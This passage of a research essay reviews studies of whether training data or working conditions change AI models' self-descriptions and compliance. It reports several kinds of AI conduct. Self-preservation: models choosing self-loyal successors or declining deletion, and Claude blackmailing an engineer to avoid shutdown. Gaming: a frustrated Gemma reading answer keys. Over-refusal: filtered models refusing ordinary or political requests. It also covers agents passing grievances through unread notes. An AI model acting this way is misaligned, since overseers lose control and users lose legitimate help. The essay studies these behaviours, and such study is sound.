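In another scenario, the model decided how to configure its successor. The original models chose a successor that takes instructions from the operator 96% of the time, while the Family, Goal and Preference versions did so 41% to 46% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they chose a successor that sees itself as their continuation. Hao and Ho describe that choice as going against the operator's instruction, but the operator gives no instruction on the matter and leaves the choice to the model.

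The same is true of the proposals to delete or replace something. In each one, the operator leaves the decision to the model, so a model that declines isn't disobeying anyone. The answers are stated preferences in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho note that they didn't test attempted actions.

### When self-description changes, does compliance change too?

Whether compliance changes depends on how it is defined. Ordinary instruction-following hardly changed in *When AI Says It Feels*, and the models in *The Consciousness Cluster* stayed helpful. In Hao and Ho's scenarios, models' choices changed a good deal when the operator had left the decision open. As published, none of the three experiments shows that a change in self-description makes a model defy an explicit order to stop.

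A small change to Hao and Ho's design would directly test whether a model acts on its stated wishes. Researchers could give the Weights versions control of a server, tell them that the operator has decided to delete the old parameters, and ask them to run the deletion. If a version objected but ran the deletion anyway, that would show that a model's conduct can differ from its stated wishes. If it quietly left a copy behind, that would show it acting on those wishes, but a count of refusals would miss it.

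Refusals can fall when a model's self-description changes. The original gpt-oss reached a decision on deleting its parameters in only 9 of 64 replies, mostly because it declined to discuss its own deployment. The Weights version reached one in 56 of 64. Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect when fine-tuning made a model more willing to discuss shutdown. By refusal rate, the Weights version is more compliant than the original, although it states firmer views about its own survival.

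Experiments on models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Šekrst describes work by Kim and colleagues, who removed the direction in a model's activity along which safety training encodes refusal. The model then attributed minds more readily to itself, animals and objects. Removing that direction should also make a model refuse less, so in this case more talk of an inner life would accompany more compliance. One likely reason is that "I can't help with that" and "As an AI, I don't have feelings" are both stock replies learned in post-training, and the intervention weakens both.

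All the training data in these experiments was about the model itself. The experiments show that a small dataset can change a model's self-description, but not whether political text can do so. If direct training on fear of death leaves instruction-following almost unchanged, political text is unlikely to reduce it by changing how the model describes itself. Political text could still affect compliance in other ways, such as by changing which requests a model treats as harmful.

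OLMo 3's fine-tuning conversations are more left-leaning than its pretraining corpus, and OLMo 2's stock account of itself became established through its fine-tuning conversations. If other developers' data is similar, a model's politics and its self-description could both come from the same few gigabytes of text. Finding a model that leans left and also complains about its treatment would therefore not show that one trait causes the other.

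## Why do models given tedious work complain about labour conditions?

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen got models to complain about their work without training them. They gave ordinary commercial assistants a job, varied the working conditions and then asked about politics. The change in the models' answers was real but small, and it doesn't show what role the training data played.

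### The experiment

The researchers told each model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, repeating the whole experiment three times with Sonnet. Four things varied independently:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Light: quick acceptance with clear feedback. Grind: five or six rounds of revising adequate work, with no explanation except that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric" |
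| Pay | Equal; unequal by performance; unequal by coin flip; more for a system operated by a human |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative; curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences; a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The experiment covered all 32 combinations, with 115 sessions for each if the sessions were divided evenly. Each model then rated, from 1 to 7, its agreement with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI. The models also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

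After the grinding work, the models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. Their answers shifted by about 2% to 5% of the scale on average, with the largest shift on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality and more inclined to say that AI companies must treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none of these additional changes.

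Sonnet may differ less from GPT-5.2 and Gemini than it appears to. It started as the least progressive of the three, so it had the most room to move left. It also had three runs, while the others had one each. With about 736 sessions in a run, an effect smaller than roughly 0.15 standard deviations would be hard to tell from chance, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini could have changed slightly without anyone noticing.

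In the free writing, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that best distinguished sessions of grinding work from sessions of light work. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes a Claude agent: "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is". But a distinctive word can still be rare. "Unionize" could rank high even if only 2% of tweets after grinding work contained it, as long as almost none did after light work.

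### How can such a small shift be a "medium to large" effect?

Hall, Imas and Nguyen acknowledge that the raw differences are not large, but they describe the largest standardised one, for Sonnet, as medium to large. Their measure is Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. For groups of equal size,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{grind}} - \bar{x}_{\text{light}}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{grind}}^2 + s_{\text{light}}^2}{2}}$$

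By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Sonnet's $d$ for system legitimacy was about −0.6. A scale from 1 to 7 is six points wide, so a shift of 5% is 0.3 points. If that shift was Sonnet's, the spread $s$ must have been about 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 points, so Sonnet gave nearly the same answer every time.

In an invented example, a model rates the system's legitimacy at 5 in 50 of 100 sessions after light work and at 4 in the other 50. After grinding work, it chooses 5 in 20 of 100 sessions and 4 in the other 80. The average falls from 4.5 to 4.2, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, and $d$ is −0.66. This effect comes entirely from the model choosing 4 instead of 5 in 30 more sessions out of 100, and neither rating is radical.

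If the answers had a spread of 1.5 points, as they might in a survey of people, the same 0.3-point shift would give a $d$ of only −0.2. Sessions with one model unsurprisingly vary less, because they are repeated samples from the same parameters under similar prompts. The $d$ of −0.6 is good evidence that the work affected the answers, but the 0.3-point shift is more useful for judging how far they moved.

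Debevc and colleagues often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point Political Compass just by changing the language of the questions. That is 2.5% to 4% of the scale, about the same proportion as the change in stated opinions after a few rounds of pointless revision. Hall, Imas and Nguyen consider their estimates conservative because the treatment was mild. This is plausible, since a deployed agent could meet far more than six rejections.

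Lichtenberg wrote that the models "strongly endorsed" the statement about radical restructuring, but the researchers reported only that the models endorsed it more strongly after grinding work than after light work. A model whose rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 would fit that description and still disagree with the statement.

### Unfair pay and rude managers

Pay and the manager's manner had little effect on the models' attitudes, which surprised the researchers. They identified the type of work as the main cause of the change, and half the sessions contained no threat. Much of the press coverage gives a different impression. Futurism reported that the models started complaining after warnings of "increasingly cruel punishments". Mint's *Can AI agents of the world unite?*, an opinion piece in an Indian business newspaper, also stresses the threats and the lack of reward. It presents the result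 as confirmation of Marx's view that material conditions shape ideas, although pay, a clearly material condition, hardly mattered. Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* correctly reports the weak effects of tone and pay.

Hall has also blurred the distinction between tedium and pay. In an interview with Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, he described the tasks as "grinding, boring, repetitive, uncompensated" and the comparison group as receiving more praise. That description matches the original hypothesis, but the experiment varied pay separately from how repetitive the work was.

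The weak result for pay doesn't prove that models ignore unfair pay, because the agents learned about their pay only once, after finishing the task, while those with the grinding job read one rejection after another. A fair comparison would mention the unequal pay as often as the rejections.

The grind condition also combines more turns of conversation than the light condition with repeated failure, arbitrary judgement and no useful feedback, so it tests more than tedium. An agent that summarised six different documents and had each summary accepted would have a boring job but no grievance. The experiment didn't include that condition, so it's unclear whether boredom had any effect. If a manager keeps rejecting good work for no stated reason, a model that doubts the system's legitimacy is partly describing its situation accurately. But that wouldn't explain why the models also became more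 willing to say that society needs restructuring.

### Notes to a future worker

In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked each agent to write a note for "a future instance of yourself" working somewhere else. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always discussed the working conditions. New agents then read the notes and did the light version of the job. On average, those that read notes from overworked agents also shifted politically.

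The agents were asked to write these notes, and the request didn't mention organising anyone, though Futurism describes them as using shared files to agitate among their co-workers. The notes are still a reasonable practical concern, because many agent systems keep notes between sessions and people seldom read them. A filter that searched for political words would have missed most of these notes.

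The follow-up also suggests that a description of the rejections is enough, even if the agent hasn't gone through them itself. This is another effect of context, not training.

### Does training data explain the complaints?

The three researchers explain the result differently. Hall told Lichtenberg that models train on "lots and lots of Reddit data" and that grinding work puts them in the context of threads where people complain about such work. He has also suggested that the models adopt the persona of someone with a very unpleasant job. Imas thinks it is impossible to tell whether the complaints come from Reddit or, for example, a textbook on the revolutions of 1848. Nguyen puts more weight on the work itself being long and unrewarded, although the weak effect of pay is evidence against the lack of reward being a cause.

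By June, Hall was telling Gilson that the experiment "did, in fact," make the agents adopt the persona of a typical Reddit user. This goes further than the evidence. The researchers measured survey answers and word choices, and they changed neither the corpus nor the model's parameters. Their results are consistent with Hall's account, but also with at least three others:

- The models may have learned from all sorts of human writing that repeated failure leads to frustration, with labour politics adding little beyond some vocabulary.
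- Post-training may have made some assistants more ready to express grievances than others.
- The models may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Questions about unions that follow a story about a mistreated worker make the purpose fairly obvious.

The third possibility is serious because Hall, Imas and Nguyen found clear signs in some of the models' writing that the models had detected the study. But a model that was giving the researchers the response they seemed to want should also have reacted to the coin-flip pay and the rude manager, which are equally obvious hints. The same result is a problem for Hall's explanation. People complain online about low pay and bad bosses at least as much as about pointless revisions, so a model that draws on those complaints should have reacted to all three. The pay and manager treatments may have been too weak, but that would need evidence.

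Testing the training-data explanation requires at least two models with the same post-training, one trained on a full corpus and one on a corpus without writing about bad jobs, wages and unions. Researchers would give both models the grinding job and the light job and compute

$$\Delta = \left(\bar{x}^{\text{full}}_{\text{grind}} - \bar{x}^{\text{full}}_{\text{light}}\right) - \left(\bar{x}^{\text{filtered}}_{\text{grind}} - \bar{x}^{\text{filtered}}_{\text{light}}\right)$$

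If the removed text is responsible for the effect, the second bracket should be close to zero. If faith in the system falls as much in the filtered model as in the other one, $\Delta$ will be close to zero and that text doesn't explain the effect. A third model, trained without an equal amount of unrelated forum posts, would show whether removing any kind of informal writing has the same effect. The researchers would also need to train each model several times, since a difference of 0.3 points between two runs could easily arise by chance. They would have to use an open model, so the first step is to check whether any open model shows the effect.

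*Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of emotional language, gives some idea of what such a test might find. It reports that Google's Gemma and Gemini models express distress when users repeatedly reject their answers, and that the other models tested do not. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed negative emotion at similar rates, but instruction tuning reduced distress in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. Preference optimisation on only 280 pairs of replies reduced Gemma's distress across different kinds of questions and lengths of conversation.

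If complaints about labour work like expressions of distress, models learn to complain in pretraining, and post-training largely determines whether they do. The differences between Sonnet and the other two models could then come from post-training, even if all three were pretrained on the same forums. A small amount of further training might also remove the complaints without deleting political text from the pretraining data. Findings about distress may not apply to political complaints, however, and nobody has compared the base and post-trained versions of a model in the overwork experiment.

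### Does an agent that complains work any differently?

The researchers report no measure of shirking, sabotage or refusal, so the experiment provides no evidence for Hall's claim to Lichtenberg that "there's no gap between what these agents say and what they do". Evidence from other experiments is mostly against a general rule that models' behaviour matches what they say. In *When AI Says It Feels*, for example, training that greatly changed models' self-descriptions barely affected how well they followed instructions.

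Hall, Imas and Nguyen could run a first test on the sessions they already have. Each overworked agent wrote several versions of a summary, and blind graders could check whether the later ones get shorter, sloppier or less faithful to the document. For a better test, the researchers could give overworked and lightly worked agents the same new task, then measure the quality of the result and whether the agents stop when told to.

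The closest behavioural evidence comes from Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They use "functional welfare" for welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals, and they leave open whether the model feels anything. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model showed more frustration on several indicators and broke rules more often, including a rise of 38 percentage points in reading the answer key.

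That is a much larger change than anything in the overwork survey, and it involved no questions about politics. It may not require frustration either, since a model whose answers keep failing has a practical reason to look at the key. Jhaveri and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning Gemma on its own narrated solutions. The fine-tuned model showed less frustration and broke fewer rules than the original, even when both had the same conversation history, so the history of failure can't be the whole explanation. The fine-tuning could still have reduced cheating in some way other than by reducing frustration, and they call their results preliminary.

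An agent that reads the answer key is still trying to complete the task, by a method it isn't supposed to use, so it is also not on strike. Counting refusals or searching for talk of unions would miss this kind of cheating.

Jhaveri and colleagues also review experiments that steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. In one, steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. Steering along a "pain" direction made models choose to harm the user in 25% to 75% of trials. Ordinary conversations have weaker effects, and contexts that naturally increased activity along the "pain" direction never led to the harmful choice. So whether such a state leads to harmful behaviour may depend heavily on how strong it is, and nobody knows how strong it was in the overworked agents.

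ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that Hall is following up on the overwork experiment by testing whether agents still turn Marxist under more controlled conditions, in what he calls "windowless Docker prisons". Docker is software that isolates a program from the rest of a computer, which should give the agents fewer clues that they are in a test. Hall also told Gilson that he wants to connect the attitudes to behaviour, for example by checking whether a more Marxist agent would summarise the news differently.

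By April 2026, Hall's lab was also running a related experiment on research misconduct. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes three groups of models: one gets no indication of whether it is being observed, one works under normal research conditions, and one is told that people will log, publish and review its reasoning. The same three groups would suit the overwork experiment. As of early October 2026, neither Hall's follow-up results nor an independent replication appears to have been published.

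### Low status and harmful requests

If grinding work does give a model the persona of a badly treated worker, that persona wouldn't necessarily make the model less obedient. Many people complain about their boss and then do what the boss wants. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, found a small effect towards more obedience.

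Models played pairs of characters of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. One character made a request from a set of prompts that models are supposed to refuse, though some are as mild as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the other character complied at all.

| Model | Complies when the requester ranks lower | Complies when the requester ranks higher | Difference in percentage points |
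|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 |

All six models complied more often with a superior, but the difference was only two to four conversations per hundred. Human raters agreed with the judge in about 80% of the conversations they checked, which isn't very reassuring when the differences are this small. The numbers are also inconsistent, since Vijjini and colleagues give a difference of 1.8 points for the same Qwen model and 1.1 for the larger Llama in a separate comparison of model sizes. In that comparison, the effect was smaller in larger models and absent in Mistral 24B.

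The researchers conclude that the effect comes mainly from pretraining and the conversation, because it didn't differ significantly between models after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. This rules out preference optimisation as the main source. But they tested no base models, so the effect could just as well have come from supervised fine-tuning, which is also part of post-training.

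In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the less capable of two models deferred to the other in 78% of trials, whatever status the researcher gave it. The experiment measured deference between models, not harmful compliance, but it suggests that a model's ability can matter more than its assigned status.

Every agent in the overwork experiment was Worker C, so there were no agents in high-status jobs to compare them with. The closest test of rank was the curt, hierarchical manager, which hardly changed the agents' political attitudes. Such a manager might still have made them more willing to carry out a harmful order, but the experiment included no harmful orders.

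## Does removing text from pretraining make a model more compliant?

No published study appears to have removed political text from a pretraining corpus and then measured whether the model refused less, followed instructions better or accepted oversight more readily. Ceron and colleagues counted the political documents in several corpora but didn't train a model without them. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who removed or varied text about AI, abuse or medicine, and it gives little reason to expect a more compliant model.

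Political text is also hard to remove completely. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) took posts on general topics from Reddit and a debating site and used a classifier to discard any that looked political. Language models could still infer the writers' politics from the remaining posts. Even a filter that caught every openly political document would therefore leave text that correlates with political views, and a model trained on that text could learn those correlations.

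### Removing text about AI

The most relevant experiment, in Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about misbehaving AIs makes a model choose worse actions. The four models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organisation, a fictional machine such as Skynet, or a technical idea such as "LLM". It also removed documents that mentioned an intelligent entity ("AI", "robot") and contained a word from a second set, such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous". The researchers labelled 529 documents by hand, and 230 of them showed non-human minds in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the corpus.

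A list like this removes a lot of harmless text. The list includes "transformer" as a machine learning term, so it presumably also removed pages about electrical substations. One removed midtraining document is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a course on networking.

Each of the synthetic documents added for two of the models showed an AI in a situation like one in the test questions, choosing either the good action or the bad one. The documents included science fiction, news articles, research papers, lectures and textbook chapters, so the experiment tested more than the effect of stories.

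The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, a model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The action that counts as misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would usually help an AI with almost any goal. Tice and colleagues wrote extra documents matching the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. They asked every question in eight formats, which covered both orders of the two options.

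| Share of misaligned choices | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Filtered corpus | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 12% |

(The last column is for models told "You are an AI assistant.")

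Removing text about AI clearly helped, but adding good examples helped more than twice as much on the article questions. Doing both lowered the base model's rate to 4%, but after post-training the combination was hardly better than adding good examples alone (11% against 12%). Adding bad examples raised the rate by six percentage points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the textbook questions.

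Post-training narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to 10, or to 6 when the prompt also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with the bad examples was the worst before post-training but ended up better than the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But the improvement occurred only when the bad examples appeared throughout pretraining. When they appeared only in midtraining, or only in the last billion tokens, the finished models chose the misaligned action 47% to 48% of the time.

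Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on about 1.9 million harmless conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates mostly stayed at their post-training levels, so the filtered model kept its advantage. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, however, all four models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and none of the four corpora consistently protected against this.

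### Is a misaligned choice disobedient?

Misaligned behaviour is sometimes also disobedient. In one question, for example, a model working in a hospital can recommend a treatment outside its authorised scope as if the treatment were within that scope.

In other questions, the obedient choice is the misaligned one. In one, the developers ask the model to "play along" with a training process that rewards exaggerated answers, and the aligned choice is to answer honestly and raise concerns. In another, the model is monitoring other AI agents and notices a worrying pattern of purchases that isn't on its list of known harms, and sticking to the list counts as misaligned. A model that became generally more obedient could do better on some questions and worse on others, so its total score might not change.

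Many of the questions, like the one about the successor, contain no order to obey, and every answer is a stated choice in an imagined situation. Models of this size can't do long tasks with tools, so Tice and colleagues say the scores reflect propensities, not the ability to act on them.

Tice and colleagues directly measured one kind of compliance, using a test of instructions that a program can check. The unfiltered model scored 62% and the filtered model 61%. Across all 11 of their post-trained models, the score stayed between 59% and 65%, while the rate of misaligned choices ranged from 11% to 48%. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining scored highest for following instructions. That is probably luck, since there was only one run per corpus, but the results show no sign that filtering made a model more likely to follow instructions. The paper reports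 no refusal rates.

The filter wasn't aimed at politics either, though it removed some political text by accident. The flagged documents include many on military and government topics, among them a report of a public hearing on how the US Department of Defense should use AI. The filter also removed documents that mention both AI and "consciousness". This could well affect how a model describes itself, but nobody asked these models about their feelings, pay or rights.

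The filtered corpus still contained most writing about human politics. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for example, the filtered model wrote that gender roles "should be strictly enforced", though Tice and colleagues chose that reply because it was extreme.

### Was the missing text the cause?

There are at least three other ways to read these results.

One possibility is that the timing of the text matters more than its content. Timing made little difference for the good examples. A model trained on them only in the last billion tokens made misaligned choices 14% of the time after post-training, compared with 12% for a model trained on eleven times as many spread throughout. For the bad examples, however, timing determined whether they did harm. A useful test would be to fine-tune the finished unfiltered model on the good examples. If that worked as well and lasted as long, the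 benefit would not depend on adding them during pretraining.

Another objection is that the added documents were too close to the test. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is some evidence against this, since none of the documents matched those questions. But the textbook covers many of the same dangers, and the same model wrote both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of ordinary fiction with a likeable AI added, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. This had far less effect than the targeted documents, which seems to me a good reason to doubt that just any pleasant text about AI would have produced the 9%. The objection doesn't apply to the filtering result, because the filtered model wasn't trained on the added documents.

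The third explanation is that removing any tenth of the corpus would have had the same effect. Tice and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with the same amount of unrelated text removed, so they can't rule this out directly. Their other results make it unlikely that the filter simply damaged the model. The filtered and unfiltered models averaged 48% and 49% across seven tests of ability. The filtered base model answered personality questions closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about how AIs behave. But on the scenario questions, where guessing between two options would give 50%, the filtered model scored further from 50% than the unfiltered one.

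Guessing could still affect the other side of the comparison, because the unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose an option by its position. If a share $b$ of a model's answers depends only on position, averaging over both orders gives

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,b + (1-b)\,m$$

where $m$ is the misaligned share of the remaining answers. Suppose that $m$ was 31% for both models. The unfiltered model would need a $b$ of about 0.7 to score 45%, which means picking the first option around 86% of the time if it favoured that one. For most prompts, the base models picked the first option 40% to 60% of the time. That allows a $b$ of about 0.2 and a score of 35%, so position bias might explain 4 of the 14 points. The rest probably does come from the removed text, though not necessarily from the parts about evil machines. The control that would settle it is a model trained without a similar amount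 of technical and military writing that doesn't mention AI.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic has made a similar claim about its own models. In tests, earlier versions of Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The company said in an X post on 8 May 2026, reproduced by Dataconomy, that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews reported the claim in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026).

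*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The blackmail test gives the model tools and puts it in a dramatic situation. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training didn't cover such cases, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a story. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

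Two results support them. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would be expected if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's written principles, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

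All of this evidence comes from adding text. Adding good stories could improve a model whatever had caused the problem. A model could also have learned the blackmail plot from thrillers about humans. To show that stories about hostile AI were responsible, Anthropic would have to train a model without them, and Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, corrected its article on 3 October 2026 because it had presented the science fiction explanation as proven.

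Anthropic's stories worked much better than the fiction in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Tice and colleagues suspect that their 6.9-billion-parameter models were too small to generalise from gentle fiction to high-stakes decisions, and Claude models are presumably far larger. Anthropic's stories also showed an AI following a specific set of principles, whereas the AI companion to Huckleberry Finn in the other experiment mostly had to be pleasant.

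Even if Anthropic is right about the source, deleting the fiction may be unnecessary. Kutasov and colleagues got one of their best results by training on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.

Blackmail is also an ambiguous example of disobedience. The scenarios give the model a strong goal in its instructions and an unethical way to achieve it. A model that blackmails someone may be resisting its own replacement, or it may be pursuing the operator's goal too hard.

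### When removal backfires

Developers often filter abusive text out of a corpus because they reasonably expect a model trained on less of it to produce less of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this filtering affects later attempts to control the model. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. An automated scorer rated the toxicity of the models' replies, roughly how abusive they were, from 0 to 100.

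| Toxicity of replies to ToxiGen prompts (lower is better) | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt at control | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asks for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more abusive than the clean model without any control, but less abusive under every form of control. The second row is close to a measure of compliance, since the prompt simply instructs the model how to behave. With that prompt, the clean model's score fell by 9 points and the other model's by 20. On a second set of prompts, the instruction barely changed the clean model's score (31.2 to 31.0) but lowered the other model's from 46.1 to 24.8.

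Li and colleagues explain this by the way a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$. Pushing the model's activity a distance $\alpha$ against $v_i$ also changes concept $j$ by $\alpha\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$ in size, so steering against an entangled concept disturbs other things. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled, and became less so as Li and colleagues added examples of it. A model that has hardly seen abuse may therefore have no separate handle for it.

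When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again. The models with 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion, and no model was given an equal amount of polite forum posts for comparison. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts built to extract harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the one with 10% 4chan text, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

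Li and colleagues may have varied the political text in their corpus without intending to. The dataset they cite comes from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where much of the abuse is about politics. They didn't measure the models' political answers, so it is unknown whether the models' opinions changed along with their behavior. Still, their experiment is the closest thing to a test of whether training on more extreme political writing makes a model harder to control, and the results suggest it makes the model easier to control.

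Other work on abusive text is more favourable to removal. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output and suppresses those that contribute most during training. The method reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with an untreated model, and by up to a factor of three compared with standard methods such as preference optimisation. Choosing text by its estimated effect may work better than choosing text that looks toxic. However, these figures measure toxicity, and a less toxic model can still ignore instructions.

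### Removing a subject and removing an attitude

Filtering works best when the aim is to stop a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the resulting model was ten times more resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge than models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. But if a model can't explain how to make a virus deadlier because it lacks the knowledge, its failure isn't evidence about whether it would be willing to.

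Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared dropping whole medical documents with hiding only the medical tokens. For the largest model, hiding tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, while dropping documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

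They then tested control. They fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and tried them on new questions of both kinds:

- The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.
- A model that could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one.
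- The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Removing a subject from the pretraining data doesn't have to make a model harder to control, but the method matters. Dropping documents, the obvious way to remove politics, gave the worst result.

Rathi and Radford reconcile their finding with Li and colleagues' by pointing out that refusing medical questions was easy for their model, which only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. Abusive text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model can't recognise it that way. This method also fails within a subject. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

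Political text seems closer to abusive text than to medical text, because although some of it has its own vocabulary, such as "gerrymandering", most of it is argument in everyday words about rent, schools and fairness. A developer who hid the obvious political terms might get a model that easily learns to refuse all political requests. The model would probably be worse at telling a request for a campaign leaflet from a request for a smear, and worse at summarising a party's manifesto. Most users would consider both failures of compliance.

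This question could be tested directly for about $315,000, based on the cost Tice and colleagues give for one of their models, about $35,000 including post-training. Researchers would train three models on each of three corpora: the complete corpus, one without political text, and one without an equal amount of unrelated text from similar sites. They would give all nine models the same post-training, then count refusals with a judge model, check instruction-following, and test whether each model stops a task when told to. Retraining a finished model to be less slanted is far cheaper, but that model would still have been pretrained on the political text.

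## Does removing political slant after pretraining change what a model will do?

Developers who retrain a finished model to be less slanted often want it to answer political requests that it used to refuse or dodge, so compliance here means doing a political task, such as writing a protest flyer. The results apply to compliance in general only if a change in how the model handles political tasks also changes its other behavior.

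### Which political requests do models refuse?

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) tested ten models from six companies on seven political requests. The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta, one of the six companies. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for text that justified or depicted violence. The study repeated each request for four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

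The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, though the 95% interval is wide (2.8 to 27.1). The gap didn't extend to the other requests. For both groups of places, models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time and refused over 90% of the requests about violence.

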